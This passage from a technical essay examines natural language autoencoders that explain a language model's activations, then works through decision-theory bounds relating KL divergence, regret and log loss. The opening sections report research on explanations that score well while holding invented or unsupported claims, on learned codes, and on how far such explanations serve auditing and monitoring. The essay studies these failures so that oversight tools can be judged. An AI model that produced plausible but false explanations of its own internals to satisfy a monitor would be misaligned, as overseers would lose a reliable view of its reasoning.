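Otherwise the loop is the same as before. The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so the right interpretation of a text keeps changing as the verbalizer's habits change. The reconstructor follows these changes closely. Over the first 200 updates on one model, its score improved by 38.8 units on explanations in the verbalizer's new style, but by only 5.7 on explanations in the old one. Some of the progress was useful even without this adaptation, since a frozen reconstructor also scored the newer explanations higher. Still, the reward comes from a reconstructor that has learned how this particular verbalizer writes.

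### Informative text with unsupported claims

To test what other readers could learn from the explanations, Lek and colleagues gave them to a separate language model that had not trained with the verbalizer. This judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the original passage, such as its topic or tense. It also tried to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates and predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. In another test, a judge with access to the passage checked whether it supported each claim in the explanation. This test excluded predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation because they could not be verified from the passage.

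Under the original squared-error reward, explanations became more useful but less reliable. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing has a log loss of 0.69 nats, explanations from the warm start lowered the judge's loss by 0.19 to 0.29 nats, and those from later in training lowered it by 0.31 to 0.49 nats. Meanwhile, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by as much as 11 percentage points.

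One of their examples shows how both can happen. The source text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the passage gives someone's real full name, but the names it supplies, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", are invented. It would help a reader identify the kind of sentence but mislead one who wanted to know the man's name.

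Flow-NLA reduced the problem on all three models that Lek and colleagues tested. The figures are percentages. The scores for predicting the model's behaviour are macro-F1, an average that weights answering, refusing and asking for clarification equally.

| Model and reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Questions about the passage | Choosing the continuation | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
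| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 83.7 | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, squared error | 77.8 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, squared error | 81.3 | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 |

The explanations remained about as useful, except that they became less useful for predicting behaviour on Apertus. But even in the best result, three in five claims were unsupported. The theory also doesn't explain why unsupported claims became rarer, because the new reward, like the old one, is based on predicting the activation and doesn't take the passage into account. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

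A reconstructor trained on thousands of explanations can use false sentences, like the earlier reader who knew that the reporter had swapped "sound" and "faulty". It can learn that certain kinds of invented names go with certain kinds of activations. Training lowers the information loss and the reconstructor's misreading loss. A person who takes "Kristopher Ellis" literally also has a misreading loss, but the reward doesn't include it.

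### Identifying a state or describing it

An explanation might help the reconstructor by describing what the activation represents, or just by containing enough clues to tell it apart from other activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward tests only for the clues. They imagine an explanation that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the part about softening bad news with a false account, such as the model estimating the reader's social class, would lower the reward only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

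Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, used the warm start to test how much truth matters. They trained one autoencoder on ordinary guesses by Claude and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the one trained on false guesses explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the other, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. Ordinary training didn't favour the truth either, since the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

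The same training quickly removed useless words. When Zhang and Turner had every initial explanation end by demanding the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 rounds. A sentence that is identical in every explanation takes up limited space without giving any information about a particular activation. Training can still keep a false sentence if it varies with the activation, because that variation can be informative.

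Some of the reconstruction may still rest on a few true details. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained to write only about the end of the passage reached 67%. These experiments used a small model and 20,000 documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on the larger Claude models, so the decline in plausibility may not be universal.

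Other researchers edited finished explanations one claim at a time. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), changing a specific claim to a false alternative detectably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses much of what an explanation contributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted claims, and found that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim, as expected if the reward depends on closeness to the subject.

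Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured identification and discrimination separately by testing which of two explanations led the reconstructor closer to the real activation. The activation's own explanation did better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than copies of itself with one claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law, in only 60.2% of comparisons, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected by chance. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

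That experiment could exaggerate the failure because it depends on the original explanation being true and the edited one false. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same language model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim is often wrong too, there is little reason to expect it to beat the edited one. The sample of 35 conversations was also small.

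The verbalizer and reconstructor in the large autoencoders show little sign of the kind of secret code that the driving agents developed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase explanations, shuffle their order or translate them into French with only a small loss of accuracy, and Denamganaï found much the same for paraphrases. The reconstructor seems to respond mostly to the general meaning of the explanation. Dingeto did find codes in a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of.

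Experiments also suggest that the explanations reflect what is in the activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Verbalizers not trained on such combinations included the expected word in 80–87% of their explanations and almost never included the subtracted word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation of a half-written couplet to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that the words pick out the right region of activation space. To find out whether the state there is really a plan to rhyme, one has to observe the model's behavior rather than rely on the reconstruction score.

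An explanation can give an auditor a useful clue even when the rest of its text is unreliable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming any finding by other means.

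Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that explanations of a model's activations can reveal things the model fails to report when asked. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

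They also tried to make the claims more accurate by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. Fifty extra rounds of training with this judge substantially improved accuracy and did little harm elsewhere, but when they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial setting, but only 44–46% of the time for a small pretrained language model.

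Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the explanations more useful for auditing. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the explanations became worse at revealing which method the model had used on a mathematics problem and when a book was written. The researchers suggest that details an auditor would want are replaced by details that better identify the activation.

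## How much can a reader lose when the divergence is small?

A reader whose beliefs are only slightly wrong can still choose the wrong action. Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting regret, which is the expected utility lost. If the reader's beliefs diverge from the correct ones by D nats, and the reader takes the action with the highest expected utility according to their own beliefs, the regret is at most R√(2D), where R is the difference in utility between the decision's best and worst possible outcomes. A developer can use this limit knowing nothing about the reader's goals except R. But the limit has to hold for every possible decision, so many readers lose far less, and two reports with the same divergence can cause the same reader very different losses.

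### The square-root bound

The proof starts with a simpler measure of the gap between the correct distribution P and the reader's distribution Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. This is the total variation distance, written δ here. For a yes-or-no question, δ is the difference between the probabilities P and Q give to "yes". If an operator gives a stuck valve a 60% chance when the right figure is 80%, δ is 0.2.

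By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, D is at least 2δ², so δ is at most √(D/2). The operator at 60% has a divergence of 0.0915 nats, so the upper bound on δ is 0.214, slightly more than the actual 0.2.

The proof also needs a limit on how much an action's expected utility can change when it is calculated with Q instead of P. Changing P into Q moves a total probability of δ from some outcomes to others. No two outcomes differ in utility by more than R, so the expected utility changes by at most Rδ.

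Let a be the best action according to P, and b the best according to Q. The reader takes b. E_P and E_Q denote an action's expected utility under P and Q.

1. E_P(a) ≤ E_Q(a) + Rδ, by changing the distribution from P to Q.
2. E_Q(a) ≤ E_Q(b), because b is the best action by the reader's own beliefs.
3. E_Q(b) ≤ E_P(b) + Rδ, by changing the distribution back.

Putting these together gives

E_P(a) − E_P(b) ≤ 2Rδ ≤ 2R√(D/2) = R√(2D),

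and the left-hand side is the regret.

During training, the divergence varies from one situation to the next. The average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average regret is at most R√(2L), where L is the belief-divergence objective. Andreas and colleagues prove this averaged bound for a listener who hears a translated message, with rewards between 0 and 1. They present it as a guide to intuition because the proof assumes a game with one message and one action, unlike their driving game.

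Even when the average divergence is small, the reader can lose a lot in rare situations. If L is 0.01 nats, the average regret is at most 14% of R. But all of that divergence might come from one situation in a hundred, where the divergence would be 1 nat and the reader could lose all of R.

The bound also stops being informative once D reaches half a nat, because √(2D) is then 1 and nobody can lose more than R anyway. The line about the command to close the valve had a divergence of 2.63 nats, so the bound is 229, but the operator's utilities span only 100 and the actual regret was 70. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of 0.69 nats, which gives a bound of 1.18 times the full reward, but a listener who has to guess the lever loses half of it.

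For small divergences, though, no smaller multiple of R√D would work as a bound, because the regret from some decisions comes arbitrarily close to the current one. Suppose a reader wins 100 for calling a coin toss correctly and nothing otherwise. The coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, but the reader puts it just below 50% and calls tails. That belief has a divergence of 0.0002 nats. Calling tails wins 49 on average and calling heads would have won 51, so the regret is 2. The bound is 100 × √0.0004, which is also 2.

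### Decisions in sequence

Most operators make many decisions, and a mistaken belief can affect all of them. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (McAllester and Singh, 1999) studies an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of its surroundings. A large system has too many possible states for the agent to track the probability of each one, so it stores a simplified distribution, updates it after each action and observation, and simplifies it again. Control-room staff who hand over between shifts are in a similar position. Each shift starts from the previous shift's short notes, adds what it sees and writes new notes, so an error can pass from shift to shift.

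The bound for this agent depends on four quantities:

- r is the largest reward available in a single step.
- H is the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. If the agent values a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ times its face value, H is 1/(1 − γ), and the total reward can't exceed rH.
- ε is the most divergence that one round of simplification can add.
- η measures how quickly the surroundings forget their past. Whatever two states they might be in now, the probabilities for the next state overlap by at least η.

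Forgetting helps the agent because old errors about the state become irrelevant. An earlier theorem by Boyen and Koller shows that the agent's expected divergence never exceeds ε/η, however long it runs. From this, McAllester and Singh prove that the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

3rH²√(2ε/η),

plus a term for the planning algorithm's own sampling error, which extra computation can reduce.

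The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, as before. The horizon H is squared because a wrong belief distorts the agent's predictions as well as its estimate of the current reward, so an error at any of about H steps can affect everything up to the horizon. The factor of 3 appears because the proof uses the simplified beliefs to compare the agent's policy with the best one, and each switch between full and simplified beliefs adds to the error.

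This guarantee is very weak over long horizons. If D = ε/η, the bound is 3H√(2D) as a share of the largest possible total, rH. At D = 0.014 nats this is about H/2, so the agent could lose everything within the bound over a horizon of only two steps. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the total over 100 steps, D would have to be below 0.00000006 nats. The bound for a single decision gives the same guarantee at 0.005 nats, a divergence 90,000 times as large. No short report about a whole plant is likely to come near the smaller figure.

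If the surroundings don't forget, the loss can be larger. McAllester and Singh's second theorem covers this case, and the loss it allows grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Both results describe the worst case, and an agent may do much better in practice. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't infer much about a long project from a small divergence at each step.

### Equal divergence, unequal losses

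Even for a single decision, D alone says little about what a particular reader will lose. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing, and its report leaves the reader believing 0.1%. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014 nats.

A reader who believes 58.3% when the correct probability is 50% has the same divergence.

Now suppose that a failure causes 500 times as much loss as acting to prevent it. If acting has a loss of 1, the reader should act whenever the probability of failure is above 1/500, or 0.2%. At the correct probability of 1%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5. A reader who believes the probability is 0.1% calculates an expected loss of only 0.5, so does nothing and has a regret of 4. A reader who believes 58.3% when the correct probability is 50% has no regret, since acting is the right choice at either probability.

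Some readers are in the opposite position. One such reader must choose between a ticket that pays 360 if an event happens and one that pays 500 if it doesn't. At 58.3%, the ticket for the event looks slightly better, with an expected payment of 210 against 208. At the correct 50%, it is worth 180 and the other is worth 250, so choosing it gives a regret of 70. The same reader loses nothing by mistaking 1% for 0.1%, because the second ticket is better at both probabilities.

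| | 1% reported as 0.1% | 50% reported as 58.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Regret if failure costs 500 times as much as acting | 4 | 0 |
| Regret for the reader choosing a ticket | 0 | 70 |
| General bound, R = 500 | 84 | 84 |

The bound of 84 is reasonable for the reader choosing a ticket, but 21 times too high for the one worried about a failure. Almost all of the excess comes from Pinsker's inequality. Mistaking 1% for 0.1% gives a δ of 0.009, so 2Rδ is only 9. The inequality is nearly exact for probabilities close to 50%, where reporting 50% as 50.9% gives a divergence of 0.00016 nats. The same error of 0.9 percentage points between 1% and 0.1% gives a divergence 87 times as large.

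KL divergence thus already penalizes small errors about rare events heavily. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on what readers do with the probabilities.

### The readers that log loss represents

A reader who only has to decide whether to act should do so when the probability of the event is above an action threshold c. If the reader's belief q and the correct probability p are on the same side of c, the reader makes the right choice and has no regret. If c lies between them, the regret is |p − c| multiplied by the reader's stakes, which are the loss from a false alarm plus the loss from a missed event. In the failure example, the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 499 for a miss (the 500 lost minus the 1 saved by not acting). The stakes are therefore 500, and the regret is 500 × (0.01 − 0.002) = 4.

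Now imagine a population of such readers, with a weight w(c) describing how much stake lies at each threshold. If they all share the belief q, only those with thresholds between q and p choose wrongly, and their combined regret is

∫ |p − c| w(c) dc,

with c running between q and p. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, explain that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no question has this form, a result they trace back to 1966. Choosing a score therefore amounts to choosing a population of readers. A constant weight of 1 gives half the squared error, (p − q)²/2. A spike at a single threshold gives one act-or-not decision. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives KL divergence:

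D(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1 − c)) dc.

To check this when q is below p, rewrite (p − c)/(c(1 − c)) as p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). Integrating from q to p gives p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], which is the usual formula. The calculation for q above p works the same way.

The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is the rate at which the log-odds, ln[c/(1 − c)], rise with c, so the population of readers behind log loss is spread evenly over log-odds. If all readers have equal stakes, as many have thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as between 50% and 91%. About as many have thresholds between one in a million and one in a thousand as between one in a thousand and one half.

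This explains why the two errors in the table have the same divergence. Going from 1% to 0.1% crosses 2.31 units of log-odds, and going from 50% to 58.3% crosses 0.34. Mistaking 1% for 0.1% misleads about seven times as many of these readers as mistaking 50% for 58.3%, but each loses about a seventh as much on average. Squared error, which spreads thresholds evenly over probabilities, would make the penalty for the error at 50% 86 times as large as the penalty for the error at 1%.

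The weights combine the number of readers with the size of their stakes, so one reader with stakes of 500 counts the same as 500 readers with stakes of 1. If a developer's real readers are mostly plant operators who act on risks of about 0.2%, log loss gives most of its weight to readers the developer doesn't have.

The same picture applies to decisions with more than two actions. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that when there are only two possible states of the world, any decision is equivalent to a collection of threshold decisions. Suppose the operator with the relief valve can also half-close the backup valve, with a utility of −4 if the relief valve has closed and −40 if it has stuck. Leaving the backup valve open is now best when the chance of a stuck relief valve is below 6.25%, half-closing it is best between 6.25% and 16.7%, and shutting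 it is best above 16.7%. This decision is equivalent to a threshold decision at 6.25% with stakes of 64 and another at 16.7% with stakes of 36.

An operator who believes the probability is 10% will half-close the valve. If the correct probability is 80%, half-closing it has an expected utility of −32.8, against −10 for shutting it, so the regret is 22.8. The threshold at 16.7% contributes the same amount, 36 × (0.8 − 0.167), and the one at 6.25% contributes nothing because both probabilities are above it.

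### Which losses KL divergence can bound

Knowing that log loss represents one population, a developer might ask how well it protects others. Painsky and Wornell answer this for a large class of losses on yes-or-no questions. A loss in their class has the following properties:

- It is strictly proper, so only the correct probability gets the best expected score.
- It is smooth, with three continuous derivatives.
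- It is convex, so for either outcome the loss curves upwards as the stated probability changes.
- A confident and correct prediction costs nothing, and neither does a mistake about an event that can't happen.

For every such loss there is a constant C, the same for all p and q, such that

regret ≤ C × D(p‖q).

Regret is the extra expected loss from stating q instead of p. Painsky and Wornell show that regret is at most C times the divergence for any C above w(½)/2, where w(½) is the loss's weight at a threshold of 50%. Squared error has a weight of 2 everywhere, so (p − q)² is no larger than the divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound twice as strong for squared error, but the theorem covers many other losses, including ones that nobody has yet proposed.

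The threshold integral gives a short proof. When the correct probability is p, the expected loss changes with the stated probability q at the rate (q − p)w(q). Because the loss is convex, this rate never falls as q rises. If the event is certain to happen, p is 1 and the rate is −(1 − q)w(q), so (1 − q)w(q) never rises. If the event is certain not to happen, p is 0 and the rate is qw(q), so qw(q) never falls.

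It follows that (1 − c)w(c) is at most w(½)/2 for thresholds above 50%, and cw(c) is at most w(½)/2 for thresholds below. In both cases,

w(c) ≤ [w(½)/2] × 1/(c(1 − c)).

So the loss's weight is at most w(½)/2 times the weight for KL divergence. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by |p − c| and integrating between q and p gives the theorem.

Painsky and Wornell call log loss universal because of this result. No and Weissman use the same word for a separate result about compression. A developer who doesn't know which of these losses matters can reduce the divergence, which lowers an upper bound on all of them. Reducing one of the other losses doesn't always limit log loss, since a forecaster can have a low squared error and an infinite log loss.

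A single act-or-not decision lies outside the class. Its loss jumps at the threshold, so it is neither smooth nor convex. It isn't strictly proper either, because every belief on the correct side of the threshold does equally well. In general, a strictly proper loss must put some weight on every interval of thresholds (Reid and Williamson, 2009, *Composite Binary Losses*).

Replacing the jump with a very steep slope wouldn't bring the decision into the class. The limits in the proof prevent the weight from changing quickly. Between thresholds of 40% and 50%, for example, it can rise or fall by at most a fifth. Convexity therefore rules out any population of readers who nearly all act at about the same probability.

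The theorem can't be extended to single decisions, because no constant C works for all of them. With a prize of 1, the reader who calls tails on the coin with a 51% chance of heads has a regret of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.0002, a ratio of 100. If the chance of heads is 50.1%, the regret falls to 0.002 and the divergence to 0.000002, a ratio of 1,000. The regret shrinks in proportion to the error, while the divergence shrinks in proportion to the square of the error, so the ratio grows without limit as the error gets smaller. The square-root bound is the best available for decisions of this kind.

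Convexity also excludes losses that put too much weight on extreme thresholds. The boosting loss, which some methods for training classifiers use, is smooth and strictly proper but not convex. Its weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2). Under this loss, a reader who mistakes 1% for 0.1% loses 0.30, which is about 21 times the divergence. If the theorem applied, its constant would be 4. The ratio grows without limit as the reported probability approaches zero. If readers who act on very small risks have much more at stake than log loss implies, they may lose a lot even when the divergence is small.

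Painsky and Wornell tried their approach on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. Several times it rained after the forecasters had given rain a 0% chance, so their log loss was infinite. Painsky and Wornell fitted a formula to data from January by minimizing log loss, then used it to adjust the April forecasts.

| | Log loss | Squared error | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
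| Original forecasts | infinite | 0.0676 | 8.98% |
| Adjusted forecasts | 0.234 | 0.0675 | 9.01% |

The last column treats any forecast of at least 35% as a prediction of rain. The adjustment removed the infinite loss and barely worsened the other measures, but it didn't help someone who wanted to know whether to expect rain. It rained in 9% of cases, so a person who never expected rain would have been wrong about as often as someone who followed either set of forecasts. The adjusted forecasts contained information about rain, since their log loss was lower than the roughly 0.30 of a constant 9% forecast, but very little of that information was useful at a threshold of 35%.

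### The value of news

KL divergence is not the only measure with a population of decisions behind it. Frankel and Kamenica consider a person whose belief moves from q to p on hearing some news. They define the value of the news as the gain, judged by the new belief, from switching to the action that is now best. This is the same quantity as the regret of someone who acts on q when p is correct. A measure of information is valid, in their terms, if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

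- News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The expected total from two pieces of news doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive.

KL divergence meets these conditions, but so do squared distance and the regret at any single threshold. The theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer one over another, other than the decisions each one represents.

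It does rule out some natural candidates, including total variation distance, which fails the condition about order. A developer might want to train on it because it gave a much tighter limit than KL divergence in the failure example, 9 instead of 84. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. If the answer comes first, it moves the belief by 0.5 and a later hint adds nothing. If the hint comes first and moves the belief to 75% or 25%, it contributes 0.25 and the answer then contributes 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. With KL divergence, the hint contributes 0.131 nats and the answer then contributes 0.562, which add up to the same 0.693 as learning the answer first.

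Frankel and Kamenica show that the same problem affects every measure that behaves like an ordinary distance, where the direct route is never longer than a detour. Such a measure is not the value of news in any decision problem.

KL divergence equals the value of news in a single decision as well as in a population of them. The decision is to announce a probability for each possible outcome, scored by log loss. Frankel and Kamenica credit this to J. L. Kelly's 1956 work. A gambler faces the same choice when dividing all their money among the possible outcomes, if every doubling of wealth is equally valuable to them. Choosing a code to make messages as short as possible on average also leads to KL divergence, so the measure doesn't identify a unique decision.

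The gambler's loss can be infinite, because someone who bets nothing on the outcome that occurs is left with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision with finite utilities could produce entropy, the measure of uncertainty that goes with KL divergence. Similarly, the population of threshold readers has infinite total weight. There are always as many more readers at still smaller thresholds, so one can't pick a typical member at random.

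Each real reader has particular thresholds and limited stakes. Because the stakes are limited, R is finite and the square-root bound applies. The gambler, whose regret is exactly D, has an infinite R, so the bound does not limit the gambler's regret.

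## Does the universality of log loss mean that one report suits every reader?

Several theorems concern the universality of log loss, but they don't show that a report trained on it suits every reader. No and Weissman prove two such theorems about compression, and both constructions start from a measure of which errors matter to the reader. A developer without that measure can still minimize log loss, but many very different short reports then get the same score.

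### How short can a description be?

Rate-distortion theory studies how short a description can be when some error is acceptable. An encoder observes a state x and sends a message, and a decoder uses the message to produce a reconstruction x̂. The rate is the amount of information the message carries about the state. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) assigns a penalty to each reconstruction of each state, and the distortion D is the average penalty. With 0–1 distortion, the penalty is 0 for a correct reconstruction and 1 for a wrong one, so D is the error rate.

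The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps the average penalty at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The minimum is over all rules, including random ones, for choosing x̂ given x. An encoder can get arbitrarily close to this rate by compressing a long enough sequence of independent states together.

Suppose a machine has to describe the positions of 1,000 switches, each equally likely to be on or off. If the reader may get a fraction D of the switches wrong, the report needs R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per switch, where h(D) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability D. Since h(0.11) is about 0.5, a reader given a report of about 500 bits can get as few as 110 switches wrong.

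### Many different reports minimize log loss

Under log loss, the reconstruction is a probability distribution over the states instead of a single state. If the target variable is everything the machine observed, the full-information posterior is certain, and the average log loss equals the belief-divergence objective.

For a report M, the average log loss D is H(X|M) plus the misreading loss. It therefore can't be lower than H(X|M), a bound that Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, use in their proofs. It follows that

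I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) ≥ H(X) − D,

so no report can achieve a log loss of D at a rate below H(X) − D.

A crude method achieves exactly this rate. The encoder states a fraction (H(X) − D)/H(X) of a long sequence exactly and leaves out the rest. The reader's log loss is zero for each state in the report and averages H(X) for each of the others, so the overall average is D. Therefore

R(D) = H(X) − D.

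It makes no difference which part of the sequence the encoder sends. In fact, No and Weissman show that a report is optimal whenever the remaining entropy is D and the reader holds the correct posterior. For the 1,000 switches, all of these 500-bit reports are optimal:

| What the report describes | Remaining log loss (bits) | Switches the reader gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the first 500 switches | 500 | 250 |
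| the last 500 switches | 500 | 250 |
| whether the two switches in each of 500 pairs match | 500 | 500 |
| all 1,000, with as few errors as possible | 500 | about 110 |

A reader who needs the position of switch 700 would find it in the report on the last 500 switches but learn nothing about it from the report on the first 500. A reader with the report on matching pairs could only guess the position of any single switch, although that report would be ideal for someone who just wants to know which pairs match.

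Yadav, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log-Likelihood Loss for Semantic Compression* that log loss also gives the same score to a coarse version of an image's pixels and a description of its content if both are equally useful for predicting the image.

The formula for R(D) isn't unique to log loss either. Dytso and Cardone (2025), in *Lossy Source Coding with Focal Loss*, study a loss that multiplies log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the reader gave to the true state and γ is zero or more. Cases where p is low therefore get relatively more weight. For long sequences, the lowest achievable focal loss at rate R is still H(X) − R, and it differs from the lowest achievable log loss only for short sequences.

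Log loss is popular in this field partly because it makes difficult problems solvable. Courtade and Weissman used it to find the best trade-offs when two encoders compress related data separately, a problem that had been open in general for over three decades. *Vector Gaussian CEO Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications* (Uğur, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2018) solves a related problem with several noisy observers, whose squared-error version remains unsolved in general. These are good reasons for a theorist to use log loss, but they are unrelated to what a reader needs.

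### Translating other goals into log loss

The first theorem of No and Weissman covers any distortion measure when a single state is encoded as one of a fixed number of messages. It pairs each such problem with a log-loss problem, called its log-loss twin, that has the same states, messages and best encoder.

To construct the twin, one first finds D\*, the lowest average distortion that this number of messages can achieve. Next, one finds the random rule for choosing x̂ that achieves the minimum in R(D\*). Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true states for each x̂, which has the form

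P\*(x | x̂) = μ(x) exp(−λ d(x, x̂)).

Here λ is the rate at which R(D) falls as D increases past D\*, and μ(x) doesn't depend on x̂. In the twin, these distributions are the only beliefs the reader may hold. A message that led to the reconstruction x̂ in the original problem now leads to the belief P\*(· | x̂).

Taking logarithms gives

−ln P\*(x | x̂) = λ d(x, x̂) − ln μ(x).

The log loss is therefore the original distortion times a constant, plus a term that the report can't change. On average,

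log loss = H(X|X̂\*) + λ (distortion − D\*),

where H(X|X̂\*) is the entropy that remains under the rule that achieves R(D\*). The best code for one problem is thus the best for the other, and the excess costs of a worse code are proportional. No and Weissman conclude that it is enough to study compression under log loss.

Log loss is universal in the sense that it can express any distortion measure. But the list of allowed beliefs encodes that measure, so one can't write the list without knowing the measure.

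### An example with three states

Suppose a valve is equally likely to be closed, half open or fully open, and the machine has two possible messages. Under 0–1 distortion, one of the best codes uses one message for "closed" and the other for "half open or fully open". The reader takes the second message to mean half open and is wrong only when the valve is fully open, so D\* is 1/3.

At this error rate, the allowed beliefs give the named state a probability of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6, so they are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and its permutations. The log loss is −ln(2/3) = 0.405 when the valve is closed or half open, and −ln(1/6) = 1.792 when it is fully open. The average is 0.868 nats, the best possible in the twin. A useless code that always leads the reader to answer "closed" is wrong two-thirds of the time. Since λ is ln 4, its log loss should be 0.868 + (1/3) ln 4 = 1.330 nats, and a direct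 calculation gives the same result.

With free beliefs, the reader could get an average log loss of (2/3) ln 2 = 0.462 nats from the same two messages. The reader would be certain that the valve is closed after the first message and would consider half open and fully open equally likely after the second. The difference between this loss and 0.868 nats is misreading loss, because the twin's reader has to give "closed" a probability of only 2/3 even after a message that the machine sends only when the valve is closed.

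*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Fixed-Length Lossy Compression* (No, 2019) describes this as a projection from the correct posterior to the allowed belief with the smallest KL divergence from it. For the second message, the correct posterior is (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the nearest allowed beliefs are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). These correspond to guessing "half open" and "fully open", the two best guesses in the original problem.

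A different distortion measure might assign a penalty of 1 to confusing neighbouring positions and 2 to confusing closed with fully open. The lowest average distortion is again 1/3, but the allowed beliefs are different. Each belief must sum to 1, and together they must average to equal odds for the three states and give an average distortion of 1/3. Solving these conditions gives exp(−λ) = 2 − √3, or about 0.27, and the following beliefs.

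| Reconstruction | Allowed belief, 0–1 distortion | Allowed belief, distance |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.79, 0.15, 0.06 |
| half open | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| fully open | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.79 |

Each entry lists the probabilities of closed, half open and fully open, in that order. The new beliefs treat a two-step mistake as less likely than a one-step mistake, which makes it more costly under log loss. This affects which states can share a message:

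| States that share a message | Log loss, 0–1 twin | Log loss, distance twin | Log loss, free beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| half open and fully open | 0.868 | 0.780 | 0.462 |
| closed and half open | 0.868 | 0.780 | 0.462 |
| closed and fully open | 0.868 | 1.219 | 0.462 |

A reader who cares about distance should avoid a message that means "either closed or fully open". The distance twin penalizes it heavily, but log loss with free beliefs rates it as highly as the other two.

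Restricting the allowed beliefs has the same effect in larger problems. For a row of switches scored by the fraction of errors, No finds that the reader must believe each switch is in the stated position with probability 1 − D, independently of the rest. Such a reader cannot be certain about half the switches and ignorant of the others, or know only which pairs match.

Yadav and colleagues use the same formula to translate squared error into log loss. The allowed beliefs are then bell curves of a fixed width, like the one behind the squared-error reward for natural language autoencoders. They also show that restricting beliefs usually makes a given log loss harder to reach. In one example, an event happens 25% of the time and the reader may believe only 10% or 90%. This reader matches an unrestricted one at only one level of log loss, 0.325 nats, where the report can make both beliefs exactly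 right.

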